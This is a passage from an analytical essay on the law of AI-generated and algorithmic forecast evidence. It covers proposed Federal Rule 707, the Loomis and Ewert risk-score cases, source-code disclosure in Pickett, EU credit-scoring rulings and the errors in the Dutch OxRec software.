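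However, none of this supports what Grigson said. Based on the association's figure, an honest psychiatrist would have given a probability of about one in three. Grigson told the jury it was 100%, and correcting him was left to cross-examination. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, arguing that jurors would defer to a doctor however weak the science was. Ten years later, he wrote the Court's opinion in *Daubert*.

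*Daubert* did not overrule *Barefoot*. It interpreted the federal evidence rules, while *Barefoot* set the constitutional minimum, which also applies in state courts. Grigson's testimony should fail the current Rule 702, since no method could support his certainty about a man he had never met. But the Constitution doesn't require states to have such a rule.

The base rate of serious violence among people like Barefoot mattered a great deal. In *Deadly Speculation* (2004), the Texas Defender Service, which represents prisoners facing execution, followed up 155 people whom experts had called dangerous at capital trials. About 5% went on to commit a serious assault. Prison prevents some violence, but it was the right place to measure the rate because the alternative to execution was a very long prison term.

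Texas courts have become stricter, at least formally. In *Coble v. State* (2010), the state's highest criminal court ruled that a trial judge should have excluded another psychiatrist's forecast of dangerousness. The psychiatrist had used his own method and had never checked whether his earlier forecasts came true. The court still upheld the death sentence because it decided the jury would have reached the same verdict without his testimony.

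### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers a human expert who relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. The party might submit a certified printout, or call a witness who, in Furman's example, "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. A restaurant owner could try to testify that, according to an AI forecaster, his business would have had an 80% chance of making a profit if the defendant's building work had not closed the street.

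Furman's committee began studying AI in 2023. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) reports that the committee agreed in November 2024 to start drafting a rule. The federal judiciary published the draft, Rule 707, for comment in August 2025. Under the draft, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702(a) to (d) if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

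The committee held two hearings and received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many people thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it could cover faxes and emails, and that "simple scientific instruments" was too vague.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to proceed with the rule for now. It had three revised versions to consider. One required an expert to establish that the evidence was reliable. Another also required an expert at trial, where the other side could cross-examine them. The committee preferred the third, which ordinarily requires the party offering the evidence to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but lets the judge accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances". That party must also give the other side reasonable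 notice.

This redraft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence". Using words from a 2020 statute, it defines the new term as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" in pursuit of objectives that people set. That definition clearly covers forecasts. Read literally, it would also cover a spreadsheet that adds up nine risk factors, but not the same sum done by hand.

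The explanatory note attached to the redraft is more useful for forecasts than the rule itself. It advises judges to consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances. It also advises them to ask what records the system keeps, whether someone else could reproduce the output, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system. Judges should also ask whether the opposing party can get access to the system and enough information about how it works. These questions are more specific than the *Daubert* factors, and a forecaster whose only evidence is a good overall score would struggle to answer most of them.

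The committee arranged to discuss the redraft with technical experts and trial lawyers at its next meeting, which the Judicial Conference (2026) scheduled for October 15 in Boston. No decision from that meeting seems to have become public by early December. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Federal rulemaking is also slow. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years.

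### Whether AI evidence needs its own rule

The Justice Department would prefer no Rule 707. Its representative told the committee that the problem had not yet appeared in court, and that judges can already require an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence. A witness quoted in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) also wanted to wait, so that the committee could write standards for machines instead of borrowing those for human experts.

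Federal public defenders replied that they are already seeing such evidence. Nicole Owens, a defender from Idaho, gave the example of software that extracts data from phones. A plain copy of the phone's contents may need no expert, but if someone uses an AI tool to infer relationships between people from that data, the tool is doing an expert's work. Andrea Roth, a law professor who has advised the committee, pointed out that a judge could currently admit such an inference through an ordinary witness without applying Rule 702.

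The defenders seem to have the stronger argument. Judges can find authority to examine an AI forecast, but nothing clearly requires them to. A new rule also takes years to adopt, so if rulemakers waited until weak forecasts were common, juries would hear those forecasts for several years before the rule took effect.

Some opponents had the opposite worry, that a special rule would let in more bad evidence. In *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation supported the rule's goals but warned that its text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A party that now hires an economist might see the rule as permission to submit AI output instead. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule as a way to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards for human experts, according to its *Presentation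 with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

The foundation's objection applies less to the redraft than to the August 2025 text. The committee's note now makes clear that a party ordinarily cannot meet the standard without an expert. But that expert may only have to satisfy the judge before trial, and Roth assumed that a written statement could be enough. The jury could then see an AI forecast with no witness there to be questioned about it. The committee answers that the other side can call its own expert or point out contradictions in the system's output, and that the judge can warn jurors not to assume that a machine is reliable. A defendant with little money may get only the warning. Requiring an expert to testify at trial would solve this, but it would also make it more expensive for that defendant to offer his own AI forecast.

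### Validation in place of explanation

Nobody can fully explain how a large neural network arrives at a particular number. According to the committee's note, if a party can't explain the process, the judge should usually exclude the output. The note allows an exception when an expert describes how the developers trained the system and shows, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

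Courts already accept judgments that human experts cannot fully explain. Fingerprint examiners can point to the features they compared, but cannot say exactly how they decided the similarities were enough for a match. In 2011, researchers working with the FBI tested 169 examiners on pairs of prints whose sources were known to the researchers. The examiners wrongly matched prints from different people 0.1% of the time and wrongly excluded prints from the same person 7.5% of the time. These error rates are better evidence of reliability than any examiner's account of their reasoning.

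The argument for relying on validation is at least as strong for forecasts. A plausible explanation is easy to produce and proves little, as the psychiatrists in Texas showed. Language models write fluent reasons for their forecasts, but those reasons may not have determined the number. A judge who can have only one should prefer 800 scored forecasts on similar questions to a persuasive essay.

Validation measures how often a method goes wrong, but a party also needs to find out whether it went wrong in this case. If an AI forecaster relied on a false news report about the defendant's company, the other side couldn't detect the mistake from the system's average score, but might spot it immediately in a log of the pages it read. The other side should therefore get the information that went into the forecast, even when nobody can explain how the model combined it. They should also be able to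 rerun the system with disputed information changed or removed. If removing one false article lowers the forecast from 70% to 40%, a jury can understand the article's effect without knowing anything about neural networks.

Validation also applies only to what the researchers tested. The fingerprint study won't go out of date overnight, but a study of an AI model can, because the vendor can replace the model. The note's phrase "low rate of error" also suits fingerprints much better than forecasts, for the reasons given above.

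### Bellin's hearsay proposal

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would fill the gap with a different body of law. As Solum (2026) reports in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Bellin thinks the existing rules handle experts and forgeries well enough. He sees a problem with ordinary witnesses, because no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant committed the crime.

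If a colleague had told the officer the same thing, it would be hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that it is true. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. Bellin proposes extending the definition to statements by AI, so the officer couldn't repeat ChatGPT's conclusion either. The exceptions would then determine which AI statements juries may hear.

Furman's committee doubted that hearsay law could help. Courts usually deal with hearsay by bringing the speaker in for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI. But many hearsay exceptions don't depend on cross-examination. For example, courts admit routine business records because companies have reasons to keep them accurate.

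An AI forecast would fit few of the traditional hearsay exceptions, so it would probably need Rule 807, which admits hearsay with "sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness". The best guarantee for a forecaster is its record on similar questions, so the judge would examine much the same evidence as under Rule 702. Bellin's approach has the advantage of excluding AI forecasts by default, which makes sense when a witness has typed a question into a chatbot. It would restrict experts less, because Rule 703 lets them rely on hearsay if others in their field reasonably would. If an economist based an estimate of lost profits on an AI forecast, the judge would still have to apply Rule 702 to the economist's testimony.

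### Ontario's draft rules

Canadian courts require expert evidence to be necessary, not merely helpful, and judges weigh its benefits against its drawbacks even when it meets the basic requirements. Ontario plans to add specific rules on AI for civil cases. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) describes a draft that would let a court require a party to identify the AI system, its training data, its inputs and prompts, and the evidence that it is valid and reliable. The draft gives priority to two kinds of bias: unrepresentative samples and the discrimination that Ontario's human rights law prohibits. Peter Lauwers, the judge leading the work, expected revised text in November 2026.

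Ontario has gone further on prompts than the American committee. Lauwers points out that asking an AI to compare a worker's productivity with that of colleagues can produce a very different answer from asking about the worker's *lack* of productivity. Prompts can also reveal a lawyer's strategy, so the draft wouldn't force parties to disclose them, but a party that refuses risks having the judge exclude the evidence.

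That seems a good compromise for forecasts. A judge can also easily check the effect of wording by having someone ask the system for the chance that a business would have survived and, separately, the chance that it would have failed. The two answers should add up to 100%. If they add up to 120%, the wording alone can change the forecast by up to 20 percentage points, and a party could have chosen whichever version helped its case.

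### How strictly judges apply the rules

*Daubert* had a clear effect on civil cases. The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the federal courts, surveyed judges about their most recent civil trial with experts. In 1991, 25% said they had limited or excluded some expert evidence, and in 1998, 41% did.

Criminal cases changed much less. Jennifer Groscup and colleagues found that appeals courts admitted expert testimony in criminal cases about as often after *Daubert* as before it. In 2000 the law professor Michael Risinger reviewed challenges to experts under the new test and found that civil defendants won most of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants almost never won against the prosecution's.

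Later evidence makes it hard to believe that prosecutors simply had better experts. In 2015 the FBI reported on old trials in which its examiners had compared hairs under a microscope. In at least 90% of the transcripts it had reviewed, the examiners had made claims that went beyond the science. Judges had been admitting this testimony for decades, including after *Daubert*.

Money probably explains much of the difference. A drug company facing thousands of lawsuits can pay several experts to challenge a plaintiff's study, and may win the whole case if the judge excludes the plaintiff's main witness. A public defender may have only a few days and no budget for a statistician, and so may never object. Rule 706 lets judges appoint a neutral expert, who could examine a vendor's validation data when a defendant can't afford to hire one, but judges have rarely used it.

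## Risk scores at bail and sentencing, where the evidence rules do not apply

Criminal defendants rarely win a *Daubert* challenge to the prosecution's expert, and at bail and sentencing they usually can't bring one, because Rule 1101(d) exempts those hearings from the evidence rules. *Article XI. Miscellaneous Rules (Rules 1101-1103)* also exempts arrest warrants and preliminary examinations, and many states have similar exemptions.

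### The reasons for the exemption

At trial, the jury decides whether the defendant did a particular thing, and the evidence rules keep out gossip about the rest of his life, but a sentencing judge has to consider his life more broadly. In *Williams v. New York* (1949), the US Supreme Court upheld a death sentence although the judge had relied on a probation report about burglaries for which Williams had no conviction. The Court thought strict evidence rules would deprive judges of information they need to fit the sentence to the person.

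The exemption often helps defendants too. It lets them offer an employer's letter or a counsellor's account of progress in treatment, which a judge might exclude as hearsay at trial. Bail hearings also have to happen quickly, and if the prosecution needed an expert to present a risk score, some defendants would wait in jail for the expert.

These are good reasons for admitting facts about a person, but weaker ones for admitting a risk score, which comes from a method that may not work. Judges are used to discounting a letter from a defendant's mother, but few have ever checked an algorithm. The argument from speed assumes a separate inquiry for each defendant, but a court could examine a tool once for everyone it scores. If a county spent 40 hours on a hearing about its bail tool and then used the tool on 10,000 defendants, the hearing would take about 14 seconds per defendant. Reliability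 tests can also work at sentencing. Texas's highest criminal court applied one to the psychiatrist's forecast in *Coble v. State*, where the jury had to choose between prison and death.

Judges who don't have a risk score still make forecasts, using intuition that nobody tests either. Defenders of the exemption can point this out, but it is a reason to compare the score with the intuition, and a court can't do that if nobody has to produce evidence about the score.

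### What due process requires

The US Constitution still forbids the government to take away a person's liberty without due process. For a forecast, due process starts with notice, meaning the defendant learns before the hearing that a forecast will be used against him. Disclosure means he receives the forecast and at least some of the material behind it. The right to contest means he can answer it with evidence before the judge decides.

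How much of each a defendant gets depends on the circumstances. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Supreme Court weighed what the person stood to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what the safeguard would cost the government. A year later, in *Gardner v. Florida*, the Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had relied partly on a confidential report that the defence never saw. A Wisconsin appeals court later applied the same reasoning to sentences other than death. A defendant who sees a false statement in a report can call a witness to rebut it, but it is much less clear what he needs to rebut a risk score.

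### *State v. Loomis*

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. They believed he had driven the car. Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and using a vehicle without its owner's consent. The plea agreement dismissed the other charges but let the judge consider them at sentencing.

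The background report for the sentencing hearing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the risks of pretrial, general and violent reoffending from 1 to 10. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning against using the scores to decide whether to imprison an offender or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor used them to argue for a sentence anyway, and the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

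Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert testified that a judge looking at the bars didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The sentencing judge refused, and said he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the scores. Loomis then argued in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that the use of COMPAS had violated due process in three ways.

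Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the scores because Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he had seen the same report as the judge. He could check its list of 21 questions and answers, which recorded, for example, that police had arrested him 12 times, and he could argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

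Loomis also argued that using COMPAS violated his right to an individual sentence, because its scores describe groups. The court accepted that a sentence might violate due process if a score determined it, but thought that a judge who weighs a score along with other facts is still sentencing an individual.

His last objection was that COMPAS took his sex into account. Because the method was secret, the two sides couldn't agree on how. Loomis believed that the tool treated being male as a risk factor, which would raise a man's score. The state believed that it asked everyone the same questions and then compared men with men and women with women. Since men reoffend more than women on average, a man would then probably score lower than a woman who gave the same answers. The court held that using sex made the forecasts more accurate, without knowing whether it had raised or lowered Loomis's scores.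 It added that he hadn't brought an equal protection claim or shown that the judge actually relied on his sex. In Wisconsin a defendant has to prove such reliance by clear and convincing evidence. That is a heavier burden than the one in Rule 702, which falls on the party offering the evidence.

The court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

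These limits are hard to apply. The court also allowed judges to use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, so a low score can keep one defendant out of prison while a high score sends an otherwise identical defendant there. The score makes a difference only if the judge would not have chosen prison without it, and in that case it determined the choice. Chief Justice Roggensack, who agreed with the result, tried to draw the line by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, but a defendant reading the hearing transcript would struggle to tell which the judge had done.

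### The written warnings

The court also required five warnings for the judge in every background report that contains COMPAS scores. The first three are that the company keeps the weights secret, that the scores can identify high-risk groups but not high-risk individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The other two are that nobody has validated COMPAS for Wisconsin, and that it was meant to help corrections officials decide on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

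A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicted that the warnings would change little. The warnings don't name the critical studies or indicate how strong the criticisms are, so a judge can't tell how far to discount a score. The comment also cites research suggesting that people find it hard to defy an algorithm's recommendation, and that even a weak number can pull their judgement towards it. It says courts would do better to exclude tools whose methods are secret, or to restrict their use until more studies exist. *Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016), another law review note on the case, argues that the court failed to protect due process.

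The worst fault seems to be the lack of numbers. Suppose a warning said that 180 of the last 400 people in Wisconsin with this score, or 45%, were arrested again within two years, compared with 35% of all offenders. A judge who had taken "high risk" to mean 80% would know how far to adjust. Wisconsin couldn't have written such a warning in 2016 because nobody had done the necessary study, which was a good reason not to give judges the scores yet.

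Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test. The court didn't consider this, because the evidence rules don't apply at sentencing. It cited studies for and against COMPAS but said it was in no position to judge their reliability, and it approved the use of COMPAS at sentencing without deciding whether the tool was any good. Justice Abrahamson, who joined the decision, wrote that "the court needed all the help it could get". She complained that neither side's lawyers could answer many of the court's questions about how COMPAS works, and that her colleagues had refused Northpointe's offer of a brief.

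### Canada's duty to check

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder. Canada's prison service used five tools to assess prisoners for psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on people who weren't Indigenous. A trial judge found that scores from some of these tools had influenced Ewert's security classification, decisions on his requests for escorted leave and the service's recommendations on parole.

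A Canadian statute requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about offenders is as accurate as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held by seven to two that the service had broken this duty. The service had known of concerns about the tools since 2000. It had studied some other tools and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners, but it had done no research on these five.

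The courts disagreed about what Ewert had to prove. His expert thought the tools were probably affected by cultural differences, but couldn't say whether the effect was slight or serious. An appeals court ruled against Ewert because he hadn't shown that the tools were likely to give false results for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court held that he only had to show that the service had failed to take reasonable steps to check, which in practice might require some reason to doubt the scores. This seems right, because the service had the prisoners and records needed for a study, and under the appeals court's rule it could have kept winning by never doing one.

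The government argued that the statute covered only record-keeping, and the two dissenting judges agreed. On that view, the service would satisfy the statute by accurately copying a meaningless score into a prisoner's file. The majority also pointed out that a bad tool can underestimate risk, so accuracy protects the public as well as prisoners.

Ewert lost his constitutional claims, as Loomis had. Those claims did require evidence of the tools' effects on Indigenous prisoners, and he had none. The two men got different results largely because Ewert could also rely on a statute that required the government to check its information. Legislatures elsewhere could adopt the same duty for bail and sentencing without changing the evidence rules.

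But the duty is weak without a deadline. The Court declared that the service had to do research if it wanted to keep using the tools, but didn't order it to stop using them in the meantime. According to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v. Canada*, Ewert had first complained almost two decades earlier. Courts that dismissed an earlier case of his relied on a review that the service had promised in 2005 and never completed. Few prisoners could keep a case going that long, and Hill and Wolfe note in *Ewert v. Canada* that outsiders glimpse these decisions only through such cases.

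### Score, inputs, weights and code

A defendant's ability to challenge a risk score depends on the information he receives. Suppose a bail tool gives a man 8 out of 10 for the risk of missing a hearing. His record shows three missed hearings, but he was in another county's jail on two of those dates.

| What he receives | What he can show |
| --- | --- |
| The score | He has a job and a family nearby, which the judge may weigh against the 8 |
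| The inputs | He couldn't have attended two of the hearings |
| The weights | Without those two hearings, his score would be 5 |
| The code | The program counted the remaining hearing twice, because it covered two cases |
| Results for past defendants | Only 25% of local people who scored 8 missed a hearing |

Loomis received the inputs to his risk score but not their weights, so he could have corrected a mistake in his record without being able to tell the judge whether it had affected the score.

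The weights can also show that a score rests on reasons a judge would reject. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that COMPAS will give a medium or high violence score to someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision, even if that person has never committed a violent offence. A judge who sees youth as a reason for leniency could unknowingly count it against the defendant by relying on the score.

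The strongest argument for disclosing code comes from a murder case that involved DNA evidence. After a shooting in Jersey City in 2017, police recovered a revolver and a ski mask along Corey Pickett's escape route. Some of the DNA samples were unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors used TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a person contributed to a mixture. New Jersey had never used the program, so the prosecution had to show that it met the *Frye* test. Pickett's lawyers asked for its source code, but the trial judge refused because the code was a trade secret.

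In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a state appeals court ordered that the code and the records of its design, testing and known bugs be disclosed to Pickett's expert, under a protective order to keep them from competitors. The court reasoned that trade secret law exists to stop business rivals from stealing information, not to conceal relevant information from a defendant. Defendants must first show a "particularized need" for disclosure. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert; how specific it is; whether a protective order or similar measure can keep the material safe; and anything else relevant to the case.

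According to the court, an earlier code review found significant errors in a breathalyser used in New Jersey, and another showed that a DNA program used in thousands of New York prosecutions didn't work as intended. The court also cited coding errors in a rival program, STRmix, whose developer says that some briefs in the case contained incorrect information about its software (STRmix, 2021).

Other courts had decided that validation studies made code review unnecessary. Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code* reports that the New Jersey judges called these decisions a "house of cards", because later courts had repeated an early ruling without examining its reasoning.

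But validation can easily miss a bug that affects few people. Suppose a bug raises the stated chance of missing a hearing from a correct 20% to 70% for one defendant in 500. By the formula given earlier, the error adds 0.25 to the expected Brier score for that defendant's forecast, but only 0.0005 to the tool's average. A validation study would almost certainly miss this, while a programmer reading the code might catch it. The programmer couldn't tell from the code whether the weights suit the local population, however, so a proper challenge needs both the code and a validation study.

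The New Jersey court relied partly on due process in Pickett's case, and due process also applies at bail and sentencing. That gives defendants at those stages a response if a vendor argues that they have no use for the code because, unlike Pickett, they don't get a hearing on reliability.

Courts may have little reason to tolerate secret risk tools, since they give up almost nothing by refusing one if an open tool forecasts equally well. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests performed as well as COMPAS. The Public Safety Assessment already publishes its weights.

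### When advice becomes the decision

Companies that sell scores often respond to complaints by saying that somebody else makes the decision. The European Union's highest court rejected this defence for some credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights. It said that its clients made the decisions.

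The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits decisions made solely by automated processing if they significantly affect a person, though it allows exceptions with safeguards. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself such a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan if the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The case then went back to the German court. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the court still had to decide whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case.

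The ruling doesn't govern sentencing, since a separate EU directive covers data processing in criminal justice. But its test is better than Wisconsin's because it depends on how people use scores in practice. Loomis lost partly because the judge said, after Loomis had challenged the sentence, that the scores had made no difference to it. The judge may have been right, but people are bad at judging what influenced them. Courts could get better evidence by having judges record a provisional sentence before they see the score, so that any later change is visible.

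Comparing defendants just above and just below the threshold for "high risk" can show whether a tool influences judges. If judges detain 70% of the first group and 40% of the second, although their risks are nearly the same, the label is probably changing the outcome in many cases. Frequent agreement between judges and the tool proves little about its influence, because both may be responding to the same criminal record.

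A second EU ruling, on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, dealt with the explanation people should receive. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must let the person understand and challenge the decision. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* adds that the explanation must describe the procedure actually applied, so that people know which of their data the company used and how. A complicated formula alone wouldn't be enough. The Court suggested it may be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result. For the man with the mistaken record, that means telling him that his score would be 5 without the two hearings.

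A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that EU law conflicts with a former Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. Private review by a judge may be adequate for a phone contract, but New Jersey's approach is safer for someone facing prison because the defendant's own expert can look for errors that a judge would be unlikely to recognise.

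### A right that defendants can use

Nobody can review source code during a bail hearing that lasts a few minutes. Courts should therefore separate challenges to a person's score from challenges to the tool.

For the first kind, the defendant and a lawyer need the score, every input and its source, and the effect of each input on the result. They need this information early enough to call the other county's jail. The court should be able to correct an entry and recalculate the score immediately. If the prosecution can't confirm a disputed entry in time, the judge should see a score calculated without it. The report should also give the share of local defendants with that score who missed a hearing or were arrested, and the number of people that share is based on.

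The tool should be challenged before the court adopts it, and again after any substantial change. The agency should have to show that the tool works. A public defender's office should be able to send an expert, at the agency's expense, to examine the weights, code and validation data under a protective order. Because the same software scores everyone, individual defendants shouldn't each have to prove a particularized need. If someone later finds a serious error, the agency should identify the people it affected and the court should offer them new hearings, starting with those still in jail.

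When a party challenges a risk score, the judge should have to address the challenge in the reasons for the decision, and secrecy about how the tool works should count against the side that benefits from the score. Wisconsin's judges receive a warning that Northpointe won't reveal how COMPAS works. If they instead received no score until an independent expert had examined the tool, Northpointe would have a strong reason to allow the examination.

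## Testing on the people and the software in use

A risk tool can go wrong in use even if an expert finds nothing wrong with its formula. The formula may have been developed in another country, and the programmer who copied it into the court's software may have made mistakes. Both problems affected OxRec, which the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year until pausing its use on February 12, 2026.

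OxRec (the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool) uses 13 facts about a person, such as age, income and drug misuse, to estimate the chance that they will reoffend within one or two years. Probation officers include the percentage, with a label of low, medium or high, in their reports to prosecutors and judges. The Dutch probation service had never applied the tool correctly, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a report by the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the inspectorate that supervises the Dutch justice system.

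### Four kinds of check and repair

External validation means testing a model on people, places or periods other than those its developers used to build it. Recalibration adjusts the model's probabilities to match how often the event happens locally, without changing the model's weights. Retraining calculates new weights from local cases. Software verification checks that the program produces the same results as the formula it is supposed to run.

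| | What it can do | What it can't do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| External validation | Show that a tool forecasts badly for new people | Repair the tool |
| Recalibration | Correct probabilities that are too high or too low overall | Improve the ranking of people by risk |
| Retraining | Fit the weights to local people and definitions | Correct a program that runs the wrong formula |
| Software verification | Find programming errors | Show that the formula forecasts well |

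Suppose a tool gives half the defendants in a county a 40% chance of reoffending and the other half 60%. If the true rates are 20% and 30%, halving every forecast makes the tool right about both groups. If the true rates are instead 30% and 20%, halving produces the right average, 25%, but the tool still rates the safer group as more dangerous. Halving can't change the AUC, which depends only on how the tool ranks people. In the second case, the county would need new weights or a different tool.

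### From Swedish prisoners to Dutch suspects

Researchers at Oxford published OxRec in 2016. They trained it on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons at some point between 2001 and 2009, using Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. Each fact about a person adds to or subtracts from a total that scales the estimated rate of reoffending. For violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364, which cuts the estimated rate to about a quarter of that for a man whose other answers are the same.

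Before adopting the tool, the Dutch probation service asked its developers to validate it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The forecasts were much too high, and the AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The developers then recalibrated the tool by lowering everyone's forecast in the same way. This corrected the average forecast but couldn't raise the AUC.

One possible cause of the lower AUC is that the Dutch version defined 11 of the 13 variables differently. For example, people counted as employed in the Swedish data if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, but the Dutch service also counted volunteers and people looking after children. Officers therefore applied the Swedish weight for employment to some people who would not have counted as employed in the Swedish data.

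The Dutch service also used OxRec on people who had not been convicted, although the Swedish data covered only prisoners. By 2025 those data were at least 16 years old. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* points out that the service could have retrained the tool during the validation, or later with the cases it had collected since 2018, but never did.

Recalibration can be sensible when local data are scarce, because weights estimated from a few hundred people may be worse than good weights from abroad. That justification is weak here, since the developers had data on 15,401 people and the tool used 13 variables. They could have retrained it on two-thirds of the Dutch cases and compared both versions on the remaining third.

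The Dutch version also replaced two of the original variables with fixed values, which works for a population but not for an individual. One was migration background, which the service dropped to avoid discrimination. In the Swedish data, 30.75% of prisoners had a migration background, so the Dutch software gave everyone 30.75% of that variable's weight. The other was severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The validation data didn't include it, so the software treated everyone as if they had none, and officers couldn't change that. The tool therefore gave people with psychosis a lower risk than its developers would have calculated.

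### The swapped formulas

OxRec has separate formulas for people who have been in prison and people who haven't. EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026) reports that nearly half of former prisoners in the Netherlands are back in contact with the justice system within two years, compared with about 34% of people given community service or probation supervision. The probation service's software swapped the two formulas, so from 2018 it gave prisoners forecasts that were too low and everyone else forecasts that were too high.

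A second error cancelled the first for some people. The software classified anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner, but because of the swap, it then applied the prisoner formula to them, which was the right one. Correcting only the swap would have given this group the wrong formula, so a service should repeat software verification after every repair. The government says the service corrected the swap in autumn 2025, but doesn't say whether it also changed the six-month rule.

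The third error was in the weight for drug misuse in forecasts of any reoffending, which should have been 0.571 but was 0.512 in the software. In a Cox model, this lowers the estimated rate of reoffending by about 6%. A drug user whose forecast should have been 50% would get about 48%, which is enough to change the label from high to medium.

These errors lasted more than seven years even though the developers had published the formulas and weights. In December 2025 the Dutch Algorithm Register still listed the tool as "In use". Publishing a formula helps only if somebody compares it with the program. An officer could have entered one imaginary person twice, once as a prisoner and once not, and noticed that prison seemed to make people safer. Working through about 20 such cases by hand would probably have revealed all three errors in a day.

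Correct software isn't enough either. Three of the service's other tools assess men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectorate found that the software calculated each score correctly, but nobody had validated two of the tools in the Netherlands. Researchers had validated the third, STATIC-99R, on Dutch data from 1995 to 2002, where its AUC was 0.74, but they hadn't checked its calibration.

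STATIC-99R also gives officers a label without a percentage. Its "high" category starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, whereas OxRec's starts at 50% for any reoffending. An officer used to OxRec could easily take STATIC-99R's "high" to mean a much greater risk than it does.

### What the 21% means

To measure the effect of the errors, the inspectorate created every possible combination of answers to OxRec's questions, more than 2.9 million of them. For each, it calculated the forecast with the published model and with the service's software.

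| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Software's category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Software's category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The category was therefore wrong for about 21% of combinations in forecasts of any reoffending and 6% in forecasts of violent reoffending. Most of the wrong categories were too low. Some forecasts of any reoffending were off by more than 15 percentage points.

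These are percentages of combinations, not people. The simulation counts a married woman of 70 with a long sentence and a drug problem as often as a single man of 22 with a short one, although probation officers meet far more people like the second. The software mislabelled far fewer than 21% of people if the errors mostly affect rare combinations, and more than 21% if they mostly affect common ones. Multiplying 21% by 44,000 therefore doesn't give the number of people mislabelled each year.

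The 21% also includes the effect of the two missing variables. The inspectorate's "correct" forecast uses migration background, which the service left out to avoid treating people differently because of their ethnicity. Some of the differences come from this decision, which many people would defend. A fairer comparison would use a model retrained without that variable, but no such model existed.

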